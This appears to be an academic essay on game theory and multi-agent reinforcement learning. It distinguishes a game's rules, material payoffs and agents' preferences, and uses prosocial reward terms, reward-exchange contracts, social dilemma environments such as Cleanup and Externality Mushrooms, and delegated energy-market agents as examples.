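The sceptic treats a game as a single object, so changing any part of it makes a new game. One can accept this and still distinguish motivation from structure by dividing the game into rules, material payoffs and preferences. Two groups of agents may have the same moves available and collect apples under the same rules, yet want different things. They are playing different games in the sceptic's sense, but it is still informative to say that the games differ in what the agents want. Psychologists and economists developed this division for human players. Researchers later applied it to learning agents, where it is harder to justify.

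### One set of rules, many games

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, writes a game as a triple (Φ, γ, π). Φ is the game form, which covers the players, their moves, what they know and the order of play. The function γ gives the material consequences, usually sums of money, of each way the game can go, and π represents the players' preferences over those ways. An experimenter controls the pair (Φ, γ), which Weibull calls the game protocol, while the participants bring their own preferences.

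Changing the rules (Φ), the material payoffs (γ) or the preferences (π) makes a new game, but only a change in π is a change of motivation. The sceptic groups all three changes together. A road toll changes γ because drivers pay a different amount. If drivers came to care about one another's delays, π would change while every road and price stayed the same. Removing the beam from Harvest would change Φ.

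Weibull's main example is a small version of the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. A proposer offers a responder either half of a sum of money or 10% of it. The responder must accept the equal split but can reject the 10%, in which case both get nothing.

If both players care only about money, the theory predicts that the proposer will offer a 90/10 split and the responder will accept it. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply at every point where that player might have to move. In experiments, many proposers offer a sizeable share and many responders turn down small ones. Researchers first took these results as evidence against the equilibrium concept, but Weibull argues that the prediction needs five assumptions: the responder prefers 10% to nothing and acts on that preference, and the proposer knows this, prefers 90% to half,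 and acts on that preference. The experiments show only that at least one of these assumptions is false, as it would be if the responder preferred nothing to a small share.

A player can rank three endings in six orders without ties, so this one protocol allows 6 × 6 = 36 ordinal games, which are defined only by the players' rankings. The subgame-perfect outcome is the equal split in 18 of these games, the accepted 90/10 split in nine, and the rejected 90/10 split in nine. An equal split could therefore come from selfless players, a selfish proposer who expects a rejection, or several other combinations of preferences.

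Separating preferences from material payoffs has a drawback. An analyst who may choose people's preferences after seeing what they do can always find a game that fits. Weibull therefore wants independent evidence about preferences and suggests asking participants to rank the possible endings of the game. The experimenter would then show everyone the rankings and ask again until nobody changed theirs.

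One player's preferences may depend on another's. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people divides some money, and each wants to be generous only if the other does. The same rules and material payoffs can then produce two different games, one between generous players and one between selfish ones. In other cases no game exists, because no combination of preferences is consistent. Weibull gives the example of a younger sibling who always wants what the elder wants, and an elder who always wants something different.

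Prosocial weights can depend on each other in the same way, even when they are separate from the rules. If each of two agents copies the other's α, any shared value is consistent. No pair of weights is consistent if agent 2 copies agent 1's weight, while agent 1 uses 0.5 when agent 2's weight is 0 and uses 0 otherwise. Weibull proves that at least one consistent set of preferences exists if each player's preferences vary continuously with the others'.

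McKee and colleagues take a similar division from a 1978 social psychology book by Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. The "given matrix" contains the payoffs under the rules of the game. Each player applies an "outcome transformation" to it, based on how that player feels about different distributions of payoffs, and acts on the resulting "effective matrix". Philosophers of economics make the same distinction between a "material game" and the "motivational game" that a theory of social preferences derives from it. For the row player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two simple transformations give the following effective payoffs.

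| Outcome | Given payoff | Altruist (other's payoff) | Competitor (own minus other's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperation is dominant for the altruist and defection for the competitor. Kelley and Thibaut also noticed that if one person acts prosocially, the other is often better off pursuing their own given outcomes than acting prosocially too. Here, a selfish player paired with an altruist gets 5, while a second altruist in the same position would get 3. This comparison has to use the given matrix, because cooperating is the better choice under the second altruist's own effective payoffs.

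### Payoffs that already include everything

Many game theorists would object to calling the left-hand column the game. On the orthodox view, payoffs represent a player's preferences with everything considered, including sympathy, fairness and spite. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that the economist Ken Binmore separates modelling a game from analysing it. The modeller puts every motive into the payoffs. The analyst then works out what the players will do and may not add new motives. If players cooperate in an apparent one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Binmore concludes that they were playing a different game.

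The reason for this rule is that defection is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. If an analyst writes down the table and then adds "but she also cares about her partner", the mistake is in the table rather than the reasoning. On this view, agents whose α exceeds both thresholds derived earlier are not in a prisoner's dilemma, however the apples are distributed.

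Even on the orthodox view, decent people can face such dilemmas. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky argues that the usual story about two prisoners fails as an example for anyone with some sympathy for the other prisoner, and he builds a case from what each side really values. Humanity and a machine that cares only about making paperclips compete for a substance that can cure a fatal disease. If both cooperate, 2 billion people are saved and 2 paperclips are made. If only humanity defects, 3 billion people are saved and no paperclips are made. If only the machine defects, nobody is saved and 3 paperclips are made. If both defect, 1 billion people are saved and 1 paperclip is made. A humane player prefers to defect here, yet both sides do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

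Altruists can face a dilemma that selfish players wouldn't. Suppose that giving costs a player 3 and brings the other only 1. Selfish players keep what they have, which is also best for both. Two players who care only about each other will both give, because giving always helps the other by 1, and each ends up 2 worse off. For the other's sake, each would have preferred that neither give. The material payoffs contain no dilemma, but the effective payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which giving counts as defection, with T = 1, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −3.

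Binmore also holds a stronger view, that payoffs are revealed preferences. If someone chooses B when A is available, B has the higher payoff by definition, so it would be a tautology that players in a prisoner's dilemma defect. Lehtinen accepts that rational players defect but denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. A game theorist observes only the choices that players make in equilibrium, and players never get to choose among all the outcomes. In an example Lehtinen borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy can decide whether to propose to Elizabeth, but she decides whether to accept, so no choice of his could reveal that he prefers being accepted to being refused.

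Even when a player does choose, the choice may not reveal which outcome the player prefers. In another of Lehtinen's examples, if player 1 goes left, player 2 will pick an outcome worth 2 to player 1. If player 1 goes right, player 2 could pick an outcome worth 3 to player 1 but will pick one worth 0. Player 1 therefore goes left, and anyone who inferred preferences directly from this choice would wrongly conclude that player 1 prefers the outcome worth 2 to the one worth 3.

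Payoffs can instead be defined by what players would choose between outcomes outside the game. This avoids these problems, but Lehtinen points out that it also gives up the appeal to observed behaviour. This leaves the view that payoffs represent preferences, and that playing a dominated strategy is irrational but not impossible. This weaker view suits learning agents better. If an agent trains on prisoner's dilemma payoffs and cooperates because it hasn't explored enough, we can say that it is playing a prisoner's dilemma badly. We couldn't say this if its behaviour defined its payoffs.

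Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, separately objects to explaining experimental results by adding concern for others to the payoffs. A utility function with enough parameters can fit any consistent behaviour, so the test is whether it predicts behaviour in new situations, and Binmore thinks such functions fail it. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, but surveys of related public goods experiments found that about 90% end up contributing nothing. Binmore suspects that newcomers follow habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people repeatedly. For example, when an anthropologist ran a public goods game among the Orma of East Africa, her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools.

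This objection is weaker for learning agents. Their designers add the concern for others to the reward directly, so they know it is there without inferring it from behaviour. The resulting policy may still not show the same concern in a different game.

Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, uses "payoff" to mean how good an outcome is for a player's own interests, as that player judges them. A player can then knowingly act against their own payoffs, which is a contradiction in the orthodox usage. Sugden considers a game with the usual prisoner's dilemma structure (2 for a lone defector, 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator) but declines to call it a prisoner's dilemma, to leave open the possibility that a rational individual might cooperate.

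Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Suppose two friends with α = 0.5 play for 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars and both cooperate. An orthodox theorist can say that they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, and Sugden can say that they were in a dilemma of interests and did not act selfishly. Both describe the same friends and the same dollars. But measuring what the friendship was worth requires comparing outcomes in dollars, because the friends and a selfish pair have different effective payoffs. Each friend gets 3 dollars and each player in a selfish pair gets 1, so the friendship was worth 2 dollars to each friend.

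### Social value orientation in learning agents

McKee and colleagues applied this division to machine learning. The extrinsic reward from the environment is the given payoff, and adding the social value orientation term produces the effective payoff. The term reduces an agent's reward when its reward angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own, departs from a target angle. Equal rewards correspond to 45°. If an agent has 10 points and the others average 30, the angle is arctan(30/10), or about 72°.

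McKee and colleagues ran their experiments in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with its apples in separate patches. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them played in each episode, so agents kept meeting different partners. For each game, the researchers trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same target and 80 in which the targets varied around a mean. The table gives the average collective return, which is the group's total extrinsic reward, and an equality score, which is 0 if one agent receives everything and 1 if all receive the same.

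| Targets | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
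| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did little better than agents with a 0° target, even though a 45° target seems to give equal weight to others. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so five agents with 1 point each meet a 45° target as well as five agents with 100 points each. The term therefore encourages equal shares rather than a large total, and is not equivalent to α = 0.5.

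The purely altruistic populations earned far more, but very unequally. Most of their agents did the prosocial work, while a small number specialised in collecting the reward, which went against their own targets. This is a version of the altruists' problem described above, since some agents have to eat the apples but no agent in such a population is motivated to.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the mixed populations had higher median returns in both games, but the evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it appears from the table. No population had a uniform target of 75°, so the strong result in Cleanup may be due more to the high average target than to the mixture. At an average target of 45°, where mixed and uniform populations can be compared, the mixed ones were ahead by about 98 points in HarvestPatch, with a standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations,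 and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

The selfish baseline also has a problem, because its agents may have been slightly competitive rather than indifferent. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the social term that worked best for altruists, and they appear to have used the same strength at 0°. If so, the agents at 0° lost reward whenever the others' share rose.

All these comparisons define success as extrinsic reward rather than the quantity the agents maximise. This is sensible because the effective payoffs of a 0° agent and a 90° agent cannot usefully be compared. It also makes the result depend on treating extrinsic reward as the game's material payoff.

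The study is early work from 2020, but researchers using the 2026 methods described earlier, such as Gao and Ventresca's two-part reward and DRIVE, still need to say which part of the reward counts as material.

### Two layers written by one designer

In an experiment with people, the experimenter sets the material payoffs, and participants bring their own preferences about who should get the money. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes both the payoffs and the preferences as numbers, and the learning algorithm receives only their sum.

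In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with α = 0.5 trains on a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 2.5 when exactly one player defects. Training would be identical if a designer put these numbers into the environment and used selfish agents instead. Any total reward can be split into a "material" and a "social" part in endlessly many ways, and the choice of split does not affect learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) explicitly leaves open whether the reward function is inside the agent or arrives with each observation.

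Reinforcement learning researchers usually treat anything the agent can't change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the robot's reward, because the reward defines the task. The agent may know exactly how the reward is calculated and still be unable to change the calculation.

If the reward function counts as part of the environment, an other-regarding term belongs to the environment as much as the apples do. This convention would settle the question in the sceptic's favour, but it is too broad because it would also place every other goal an agent has in the environment. No difference between agents could then count as a difference in motivation.

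Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a division of the learner's environment that fits animals better. The external part is the world around the animal, and the internal part includes its body and the systems that produce reward signals. On this view, all reward signals come from inside the animal. Extrinsic and intrinsic motivation each depend on both parts, so the division doesn't separate them. The reward from food depends on how hungry the animal is as well as on the food. In a classic experiment, monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours with no outside reward, but their enjoyment still depended on the puzzles, which belong to the external part.

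A designer can also move the boundary between agent and environment without changing the system. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses problems in which a designer can count a step that processes the agent's input as part of either the agent or the environment. The value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, depend on that choice. If even these standard quantities vary with the boundary, we can't use the boundary to determine which rewards are material.

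### Four candidates for the material payoff

A researcher could define the material payoff as whatever reward the environment's code outputs, which is close to what McKee and colleagues do. This number is exact, and anyone who runs the same version of Cleanup will get the same rewards for the same actions. But the distinction between material payoffs and preferences then depends on how someone organised the software. If a programmer moves the social term from the agent's file to the environment's file, the material payoff changes even though every agent trains on the same rewards. These rewards may also contain earlier attempts to influence behaviour. In Harvest and Cleanup, they include a 50-point fine for being hit by a beam, which the designers provided so that agents could discourage free-riding.

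Another possibility is to treat the score that the experimenter reports as the material payoff. Reported scores at least show what the researchers were trying to improve. However, a collective return measures the whole group, and describing a dilemma requires a payoff for each agent. The choice of score can also determine whether a population ranks best or worst. In HarvestPatch, the purely altruistic populations had the highest collective return and the lowest equality.

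Physical events, such as apples eaten and waste removed, avoid both difficulties. They stay the same wherever the programmer puts the reward calculation and whichever score the researchers publish. They also fit Weibull's definition well, because material consequences needn't be numbers. They can differ a good deal from the extrinsic reward. In Cleanup, the selfish populations had an average collective return of −9.9, although the number of apples eaten can't be negative. A group that ate nothing would get about this result if one agent hit another with the beam once every five episodes, since each hit lowers the pair's combined reward by 51 points.

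The events in a game have no built-in ranking. Harvest is a dilemma only if agents do better with more apples, and its payoffs also depend on how many apples make up for being hit. The designers set this number at 50, but nothing in the simulated world determines it. The agents do not need food, and an apple is good for an agent only because the designers gave it a reward of 1. If the designers had rewarded agents for removing waste instead of collecting apples, Cleanup would have the same map, river and possible actions, but no conflict between the individual's interest and the group's need for a clean river.

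A valuation could come from the person or organisation the agent works for. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) calls this "objective goals", where a designer has preferences about what a separate learning agent does. The designer may also see more than the agent. In HarvestPatch, the map is 24 by 26 squares and an agent sees a 15 by 15 window, so a designer could care about patches that the agent can't see.

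The owner's objective is the best anchor of the four because it exists independently of the reward in training, but it may be hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that designers can't specify their preferences exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates them. A study could still record the physical events and state whose valuation it applies to them. The claim that better motives produced better results would then mean specifically that, under the same rules and valuation of events, agents trained on one reward produced better outcomes than agents trained on another.

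### Rewards that serve another goal

Research on single agents has used this kind of comparison for some time. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask what sort of reward function a designer, or evolution, should give to a learner. The later article by Singh and colleagues sets the problem out in full. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole lifetime, and the agent never has to see this score. The agent learns from a reward function r, and the best r is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

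$$r^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here E is an environment drawn from those the agent might face, and h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in E. Sorg's thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) is named after this task.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that rewarding the agent for exactly what F measures can work very badly, even though it is the obvious choice. A simulated bird looks for worms on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, always at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. After the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

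Birds rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5. The rewarded birds planned as if their current observation contained all the relevant information. They came to expect food where they had found it before, and most got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. Birds with this reward function kept moving through the corridors and ate 408.7 worms.

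Only the bird's reward changed, while the grid, the worms and the standard of success stayed the same. We can naturally say that a change of motivation improved performance, regardless of which file contains the reward function. Singh and colleagues add that potential-based shaping could not have had this effect, because its influence on behaviour fades as the agent learns, and the bird needed a lasting reason to explore.

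The experiments support a distinction between the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which someone else judges the result, but not the usual distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that "there are no hard and fast features" separating these two kinds of reward. Eating is more directly connected to reproductive success than play is, but both only help to predict it.

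When there are several agents, the number of owners matters. Suppose two owners each want the highest material payoff for their own agent in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each can give its agent a weight of α = 0 or α = 0.5. An agent with α = 0.5 cooperates and an agent with α = 0 defects, whatever the other does. If both owners choose 0.5, each gets 3, and if both choose 0, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the owner of the selfish agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. The owners therefore face the same dilemma that their agents would have faced, and each does better by building a selfish agent.

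This problem doesn't arise if one person owns both agents and wants the highest total. The owner gives both agents a weight of 0.5, which yields 6, against 5 or 2 for the alternatives. Most of the experiments with Harvest and Cleanup have this setup, because a single team writes every agent's reward and hopes for a high collective return. They show what a designer who controls the whole group can achieve, but not whether rival carmakers, for example, would each choose to put the same concern for others into their own vehicles.

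## One reward formula read as a preference, a contract or a rule

Some added reward terms have no obvious place in the division between rules, material payoffs and preferences. Take a one-shot game in which each of two agents can either pick 1 apple for itself or do some work that brings the other agent 5. Working is cooperation and picking is defection. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so defection is dominant for selfish players. Now suppose a designer trains each agent on three quarters of its own reward and one quarter of the other's:

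$$r_1' = \tfrac{3}{4}r_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}r_2 \qquad r_2' = \tfrac{3}{4}r_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}r_1$$

A lone defector now trains on a reward of 4.5 instead of 6, and a lone cooperator on 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy for both agents, but the formula doesn't show whether the agents or their environment changed.

### Three descriptions of the same quarter

The weight of a quarter on the partner's reward could be read as a preference. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a term of this kind as making agents "care about the rewards of their partners". On this reading, each agent keeps the apples the rules give it and has a prosocial weight of α = 0.25.

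It could also be a contract. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let agents commit, before they play, to keep a share s of their future rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each then receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

which is the formula above when n = 2 and s = 3/4. They call this reward exchange, and it works for entirely selfish agents. An agent that gives away part of its reward gives the others a stake in its success, and it can come out ahead if they then treat it better. In their own two-player example, cooperation brings the other player 3 rather than 5, and a share of exactly three quarters leaves both players indifferent, so they have to keep slightly less. The scheme needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a way to make the commitment binding.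 Willis and colleagues suggest courts, smart contracts (computer code that makes the payments automatically), or programs that play on the agents' behalf and can inspect one another beforehand.

Finally, the formula could describe a rule of the environment that sends a quarter of every harvest to the other agent. The agents then don't need to care about each other or make an agreement.

The learning algorithm receives the same total reward in all three cases, so training and the resulting policies are the same, provided that the agents signed any contract before training began. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead makes negotiation part of the game. One agent proposes a contract and any agent can veto it, which adds moves and states that agents with a built-in preference would never encounter.

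Even a contract with different terms can produce the same payoffs as a preference. Christoffersen and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, and a contract that requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. If only one defects, both end up with −1.5, the same as if each weighed the two payoffs equally.

Researchers label such formulas differently. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, has agents share random proportions of their rewards, and calls the proportions "social preferences" but the method an "environment augmentation". Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, let agents take on part of one another's losses and describe this as "changing the definition of the original game". *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy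 in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses a transfer in which an agent loses whatever it gives. In all three, an agent trains on a weighted sum of everyone's rewards or losses.

### Mushrooms that pay everyone

The rules of Externality Mushrooms, an environment in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), include sharing. Agents walk around a map and eat mushrooms of four colours. With five agents, the rewards are as follows.

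| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other agent | Steps to digest | Chance of regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 when an agent eats any mushroom |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 when an agent eats a green or blue one |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.6 when an agent eats a blue one |
| Orange | −0.1 | 0 | not given | 1 when an agent eats an orange one |

An agent can't move while it digests, and eating an orange mushroom also destroys each red one with probability 0.25.

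A single prosocial weight couldn't replace these rules, because it would share every reward in the same proportion, while here the eater keeps all of a red mushroom's reward and gets none of a blue one's. One could still describe the agents as caring about each other only when someone eats a green or blue mushroom, but nobody would choose that description without knowing the rules. A contract doesn't fit well either, because the 2 points from a green mushroom belong to nobody until the environment divides them.

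In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a mushroom-eating game on their individual rewards alone, starting with one agent and gradually adding more. The agents learned to eat green mushrooms. This was in their own interest because eating one makes more grow, and the agent that ate it gets a fifth of the reward each time another agent later eats one of those. Adding reward exchange after this training slightly reduced the group's total reward.

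Agents that trained without this gradual build-up ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. A green mushroom gives its eater a reward of 2/n, which is 2 for a lone agent, 1 with two agents and 0.4 with five. Agents that started in small groups could learn the value of green mushrooms while the immediate reward was still large. Someone who saw only the final behaviour might call the agents trained with the build-up generous and the others selfish, although both had the same motives and rules.

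### Agents that don't share their owners' payoffs

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026), the social term clearly belongs to the agents. Households delegate the timing of their appliances to software, and electricity costs more when many appliances run at once. In one example, two households pay $500 each if both run a 5-kilowatt appliance at their preferred time. If one moves to the other half of the day, its cost is $550, including $300 of inconvenience, and the other pays $250. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household wants to be the one that moves.

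The study reduces this to a small game of costs. If both households keep their preferred time, each has a cost of 1. If one moves, its cost is 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1, and the other's is 0. If both move, they collide again and each has a cost of 2 + p. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to keep their preferred time. In a repeated game, the households can take turns moving, which benefits both if p is less than the discount factor γ.

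Perera and colleagues give an agent a bonus for accepting a cost that lowers prices for others, if the agent's own cost and the population's cost are both below average. The agent needs to see only total demand and prices. In simulations where more successful strategies spread, with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.51, populations without the bonus mostly ended up never giving way. Populations with the bonus learned to take turns, which reduced the owners' costs by about 25% on average.

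The agents' payoffs are now very different from their owners'. Under turn-taking, the owner whose agent gives way first has an average discounted cost of 0.99, and the other owner has a cost of 0.51. The bonus in the study's formula is 100 × (1 − γ), or 49 points, so the agents' own costs are about −48. No household gains or loses those 49 points, so Perera and colleagues rightly judge the scheme by the owners' costs.

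When agents with the bonus were paired with agents without it, both sides did better than when neither had it. At low discount factors, the side without the bonus gained more, because the agents with the bonus were more likely to give way first. The bonus is a preference that an owner installs in a device. It can't be a rule of the market, since everyone faces the same price table, and it isn't a contract, since the other households did not agree to it.

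Such a preference can also work against the owner. The owner whose agent gives way first loses (1 + p)/(1 + γ). When γ is below p, this is more than the loss of 1 that the owner would have had if nobody had ever given way. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, for example, the loss is 1.15. The outcome still scores very well on the agent's own objective, because its bonus is now worth 70. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) calls it a control problem when an agent doesn't act on its owner's objective, and a cooperation problem when agents do act on their owners' objectives and still reach a bad result. The bonus solves a cooperation problem by deliberately creating a control problem, which leaves one of the owners worse off when the discount factor is low.

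### Moving, replacing and cancelling

It is fairly clear where the social term belongs in the mushroom and energy cases, but with the three-quarters formula someone has to change something to find out. The table shows how many apples agents 1 and 2 end up with, counting any payments, if they keep learning after the change and settle on their dominant actions.

| Change | If the quarter is a preference | If it is a contract | If it is a rule |
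|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both agents move to a copy of the game that has no splitting rule | 5, 5 | 5, 5 if the contract covers the new game, otherwise 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A selfish newcomer replaces agent 2 | 0, 6 | 1, 1, unless the newcomer signs | 5, 5 |
| Agent 1's side cancels what it controls | 6, 0 | 1.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |

Moving the agents distinguishes a preference from a rule only if they keep learning. A trained policy doesn't contain the reward formula that produced it, so if the designer stops training and moves the finished networks, they will keep cooperating in all three cases because they learned to cooperate. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to specify which part of the reward calculation moves with the agent.

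Replacing an agent gives a different result in each column. The choice of column is still partly a matter of convention, because a designer's training script may add the quarter to any agent plugged into it. A new agent would then cooperate too, and one could count the script as part of every agent or as part of the world. The energy study leaves less room for this choice, because one household can buy the device while its neighbour does not.

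Cancelling is the most informative test, because an agent controls different things under a preference and under a contract. Under a preference, agent 1's designer controls the weight agent 1 gives to agent 2's apples. If the designer sets this weight to zero, agent 1 defects and agent 2 continues to cooperate. Under a contract, agent 1 controls how much of its own harvest it hands over. If it stops handing over a share, agent 2 no longer gains from agent 1's harvest and defects. Agent 1 continues to cooperate because it still receives a quarter of agent 2's harvest, so it gives up 1 apple by cooperating and gets 1.25 back. If agent 2 then stopped handing over its share too, both would defect and get 1 each. Under a rule, neither agent can cancel anything, but whoever runs the environment can.

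The method by Gemp and colleagues divides control in the same way. Each agent decides how to distribute its own loss, but not how much of the others' losses it receives. In their three-agent example, agent 1 trains on 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of agent 2's and 0.5 of agent 3's, and it sets only the 0.9. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents learn to give rewards directly to one another. In one of their games, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Receiving a reward of 2 makes pulling the lever worthwhile. This reward is part of the recipient's total, but the giver sets it, and Yang and colleagues distinguish it from intrinsic rewards, which modify an agent's own total.

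Contracts also differ from preferences in that agents can refuse them. Both agents in the example would accept reward exchange if the alternative were mutual defection, since each would get 5 instead of 1. But free bargaining needn't lead to this contract. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if the agents can see the full state of the game and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible total reward. But the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain. In the example, the highest total is 10 and the other agent gets 1 if it refuses, so the proposer could keep 9 by demanding a payment on signing. Two agents that cared about each other and had no contract would get 5 each.

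Sometimes an agent would not sign the contract. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, where a player who expects the other to give way can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the contract.

### Totals and welfare

A contract that transfers reward between two agents leaves their total unchanged. In the example, the two shaped rewards always add up to r₁ + r₂, whether the quarter is a preference, a contract or a rule, so checking that the total is conserved can't tell the three readings apart.

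A formula that fails the test is more informative, but only if the numbers stand for something real. Suppose each agent trains on its own reward plus a third of the other's. Multiplying by three quarters gives the original formula, so the best replies are the same, but the two agents' rewards add up to a third more than under the original. If the rewards are only training signals, this is a difference of scale. If they are apples, the extra ones have to come from outside the pair, so the formula can't describe a simple exchange between the agents. It could still describe an environment that adds apples to every harvest.

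*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares two kinds of gift. In one, the giver loses as much as it gives. In the other, gifts come from a separate budget that is renewed each episode, so they add to the total. A gift of a given size gives the recipient the same reward either way, so the recipient can't tell from that reward whether the gift came from the giver or the budget.

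The choice of whose welfare to count affects how one describes the result, but not how the agents behave. A lone cooperator trains on a reward of 1.5, a quarter of the other agent's 6 apples, whether that quarter is read as a preference, a contract or a rule. If it is a preference, the cooperator has no apples and is pleased about the other agent's 6. If it is a contract or a rule, the cooperator has 1.5 apples.

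The same question arises in Cleanup. After training with reward exchange, Willis and colleagues found that one of seven agents cleaned full-time, harvesting no apples but receiving a share of the other agents' rewards. Under a contract, that share compensates the agent for cleaning, whereas if the share is only a preference, the agent receives nothing itself and cleans for the others' benefit. The agent's behaviour can't show which description is right, because the policy is the same under both. The question is easier to answer in the energy market, because the owners have electricity bills that exist independently of the agents' rewards.

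### The bookkeeping objection

A critic could accept all these calculations and still say that "preference", "contract" and "rule" are only labels. On this view, nothing in the system distinguishes a preference from a rule, because the training data and policies are identical. Jiang's point that the boundary between agent and environment can be moved supports part of this view.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame the observer chooses. The frame fixes the system's boundary, which variables count as causes, what counts as having a goal and what counts as adapting. For instance, an observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so. They consider these choices arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof.

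For a single training run that nobody will ever alter, the critic is right. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has found a similar limit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent's true reward can't be identified from one fixed environment. But if experimenters can change how actions affect the world, a few experiments recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough for a certain class of agents that randomise their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of training data, two rewards can be indistinguishable in the training environment yet differ by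 any amount wherever a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

These results don't fully answer the critic, because they assume that the reward stays with the agent when the environment changes. A preference would stay with the agent but a rule would not, so an experimenter who makes this assumption has already chosen between them. Where to draw the boundary may be a convention, but the choice changes what we should predict when the agents move to a new game. If the quarter goes with them, they get 5 apples each, and if it stays behind, they get 1. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

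The difference matters for the optimist's claim that agents with better motives would keep the peace without courts or police. Someone or something has to enforce a contract, and someone has to maintain a rule, so if simulated agents cooperate because of a quarter share, their cooperation supports this claim only if the share is a preference. But a preference also protects them least. When a selfish newcomer replaces agent 2, an agent that cares about its partner keeps cooperating and gets nothing, while under a splitting rule it would still get 5.

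## What can and cannot be written as a change of payoffs

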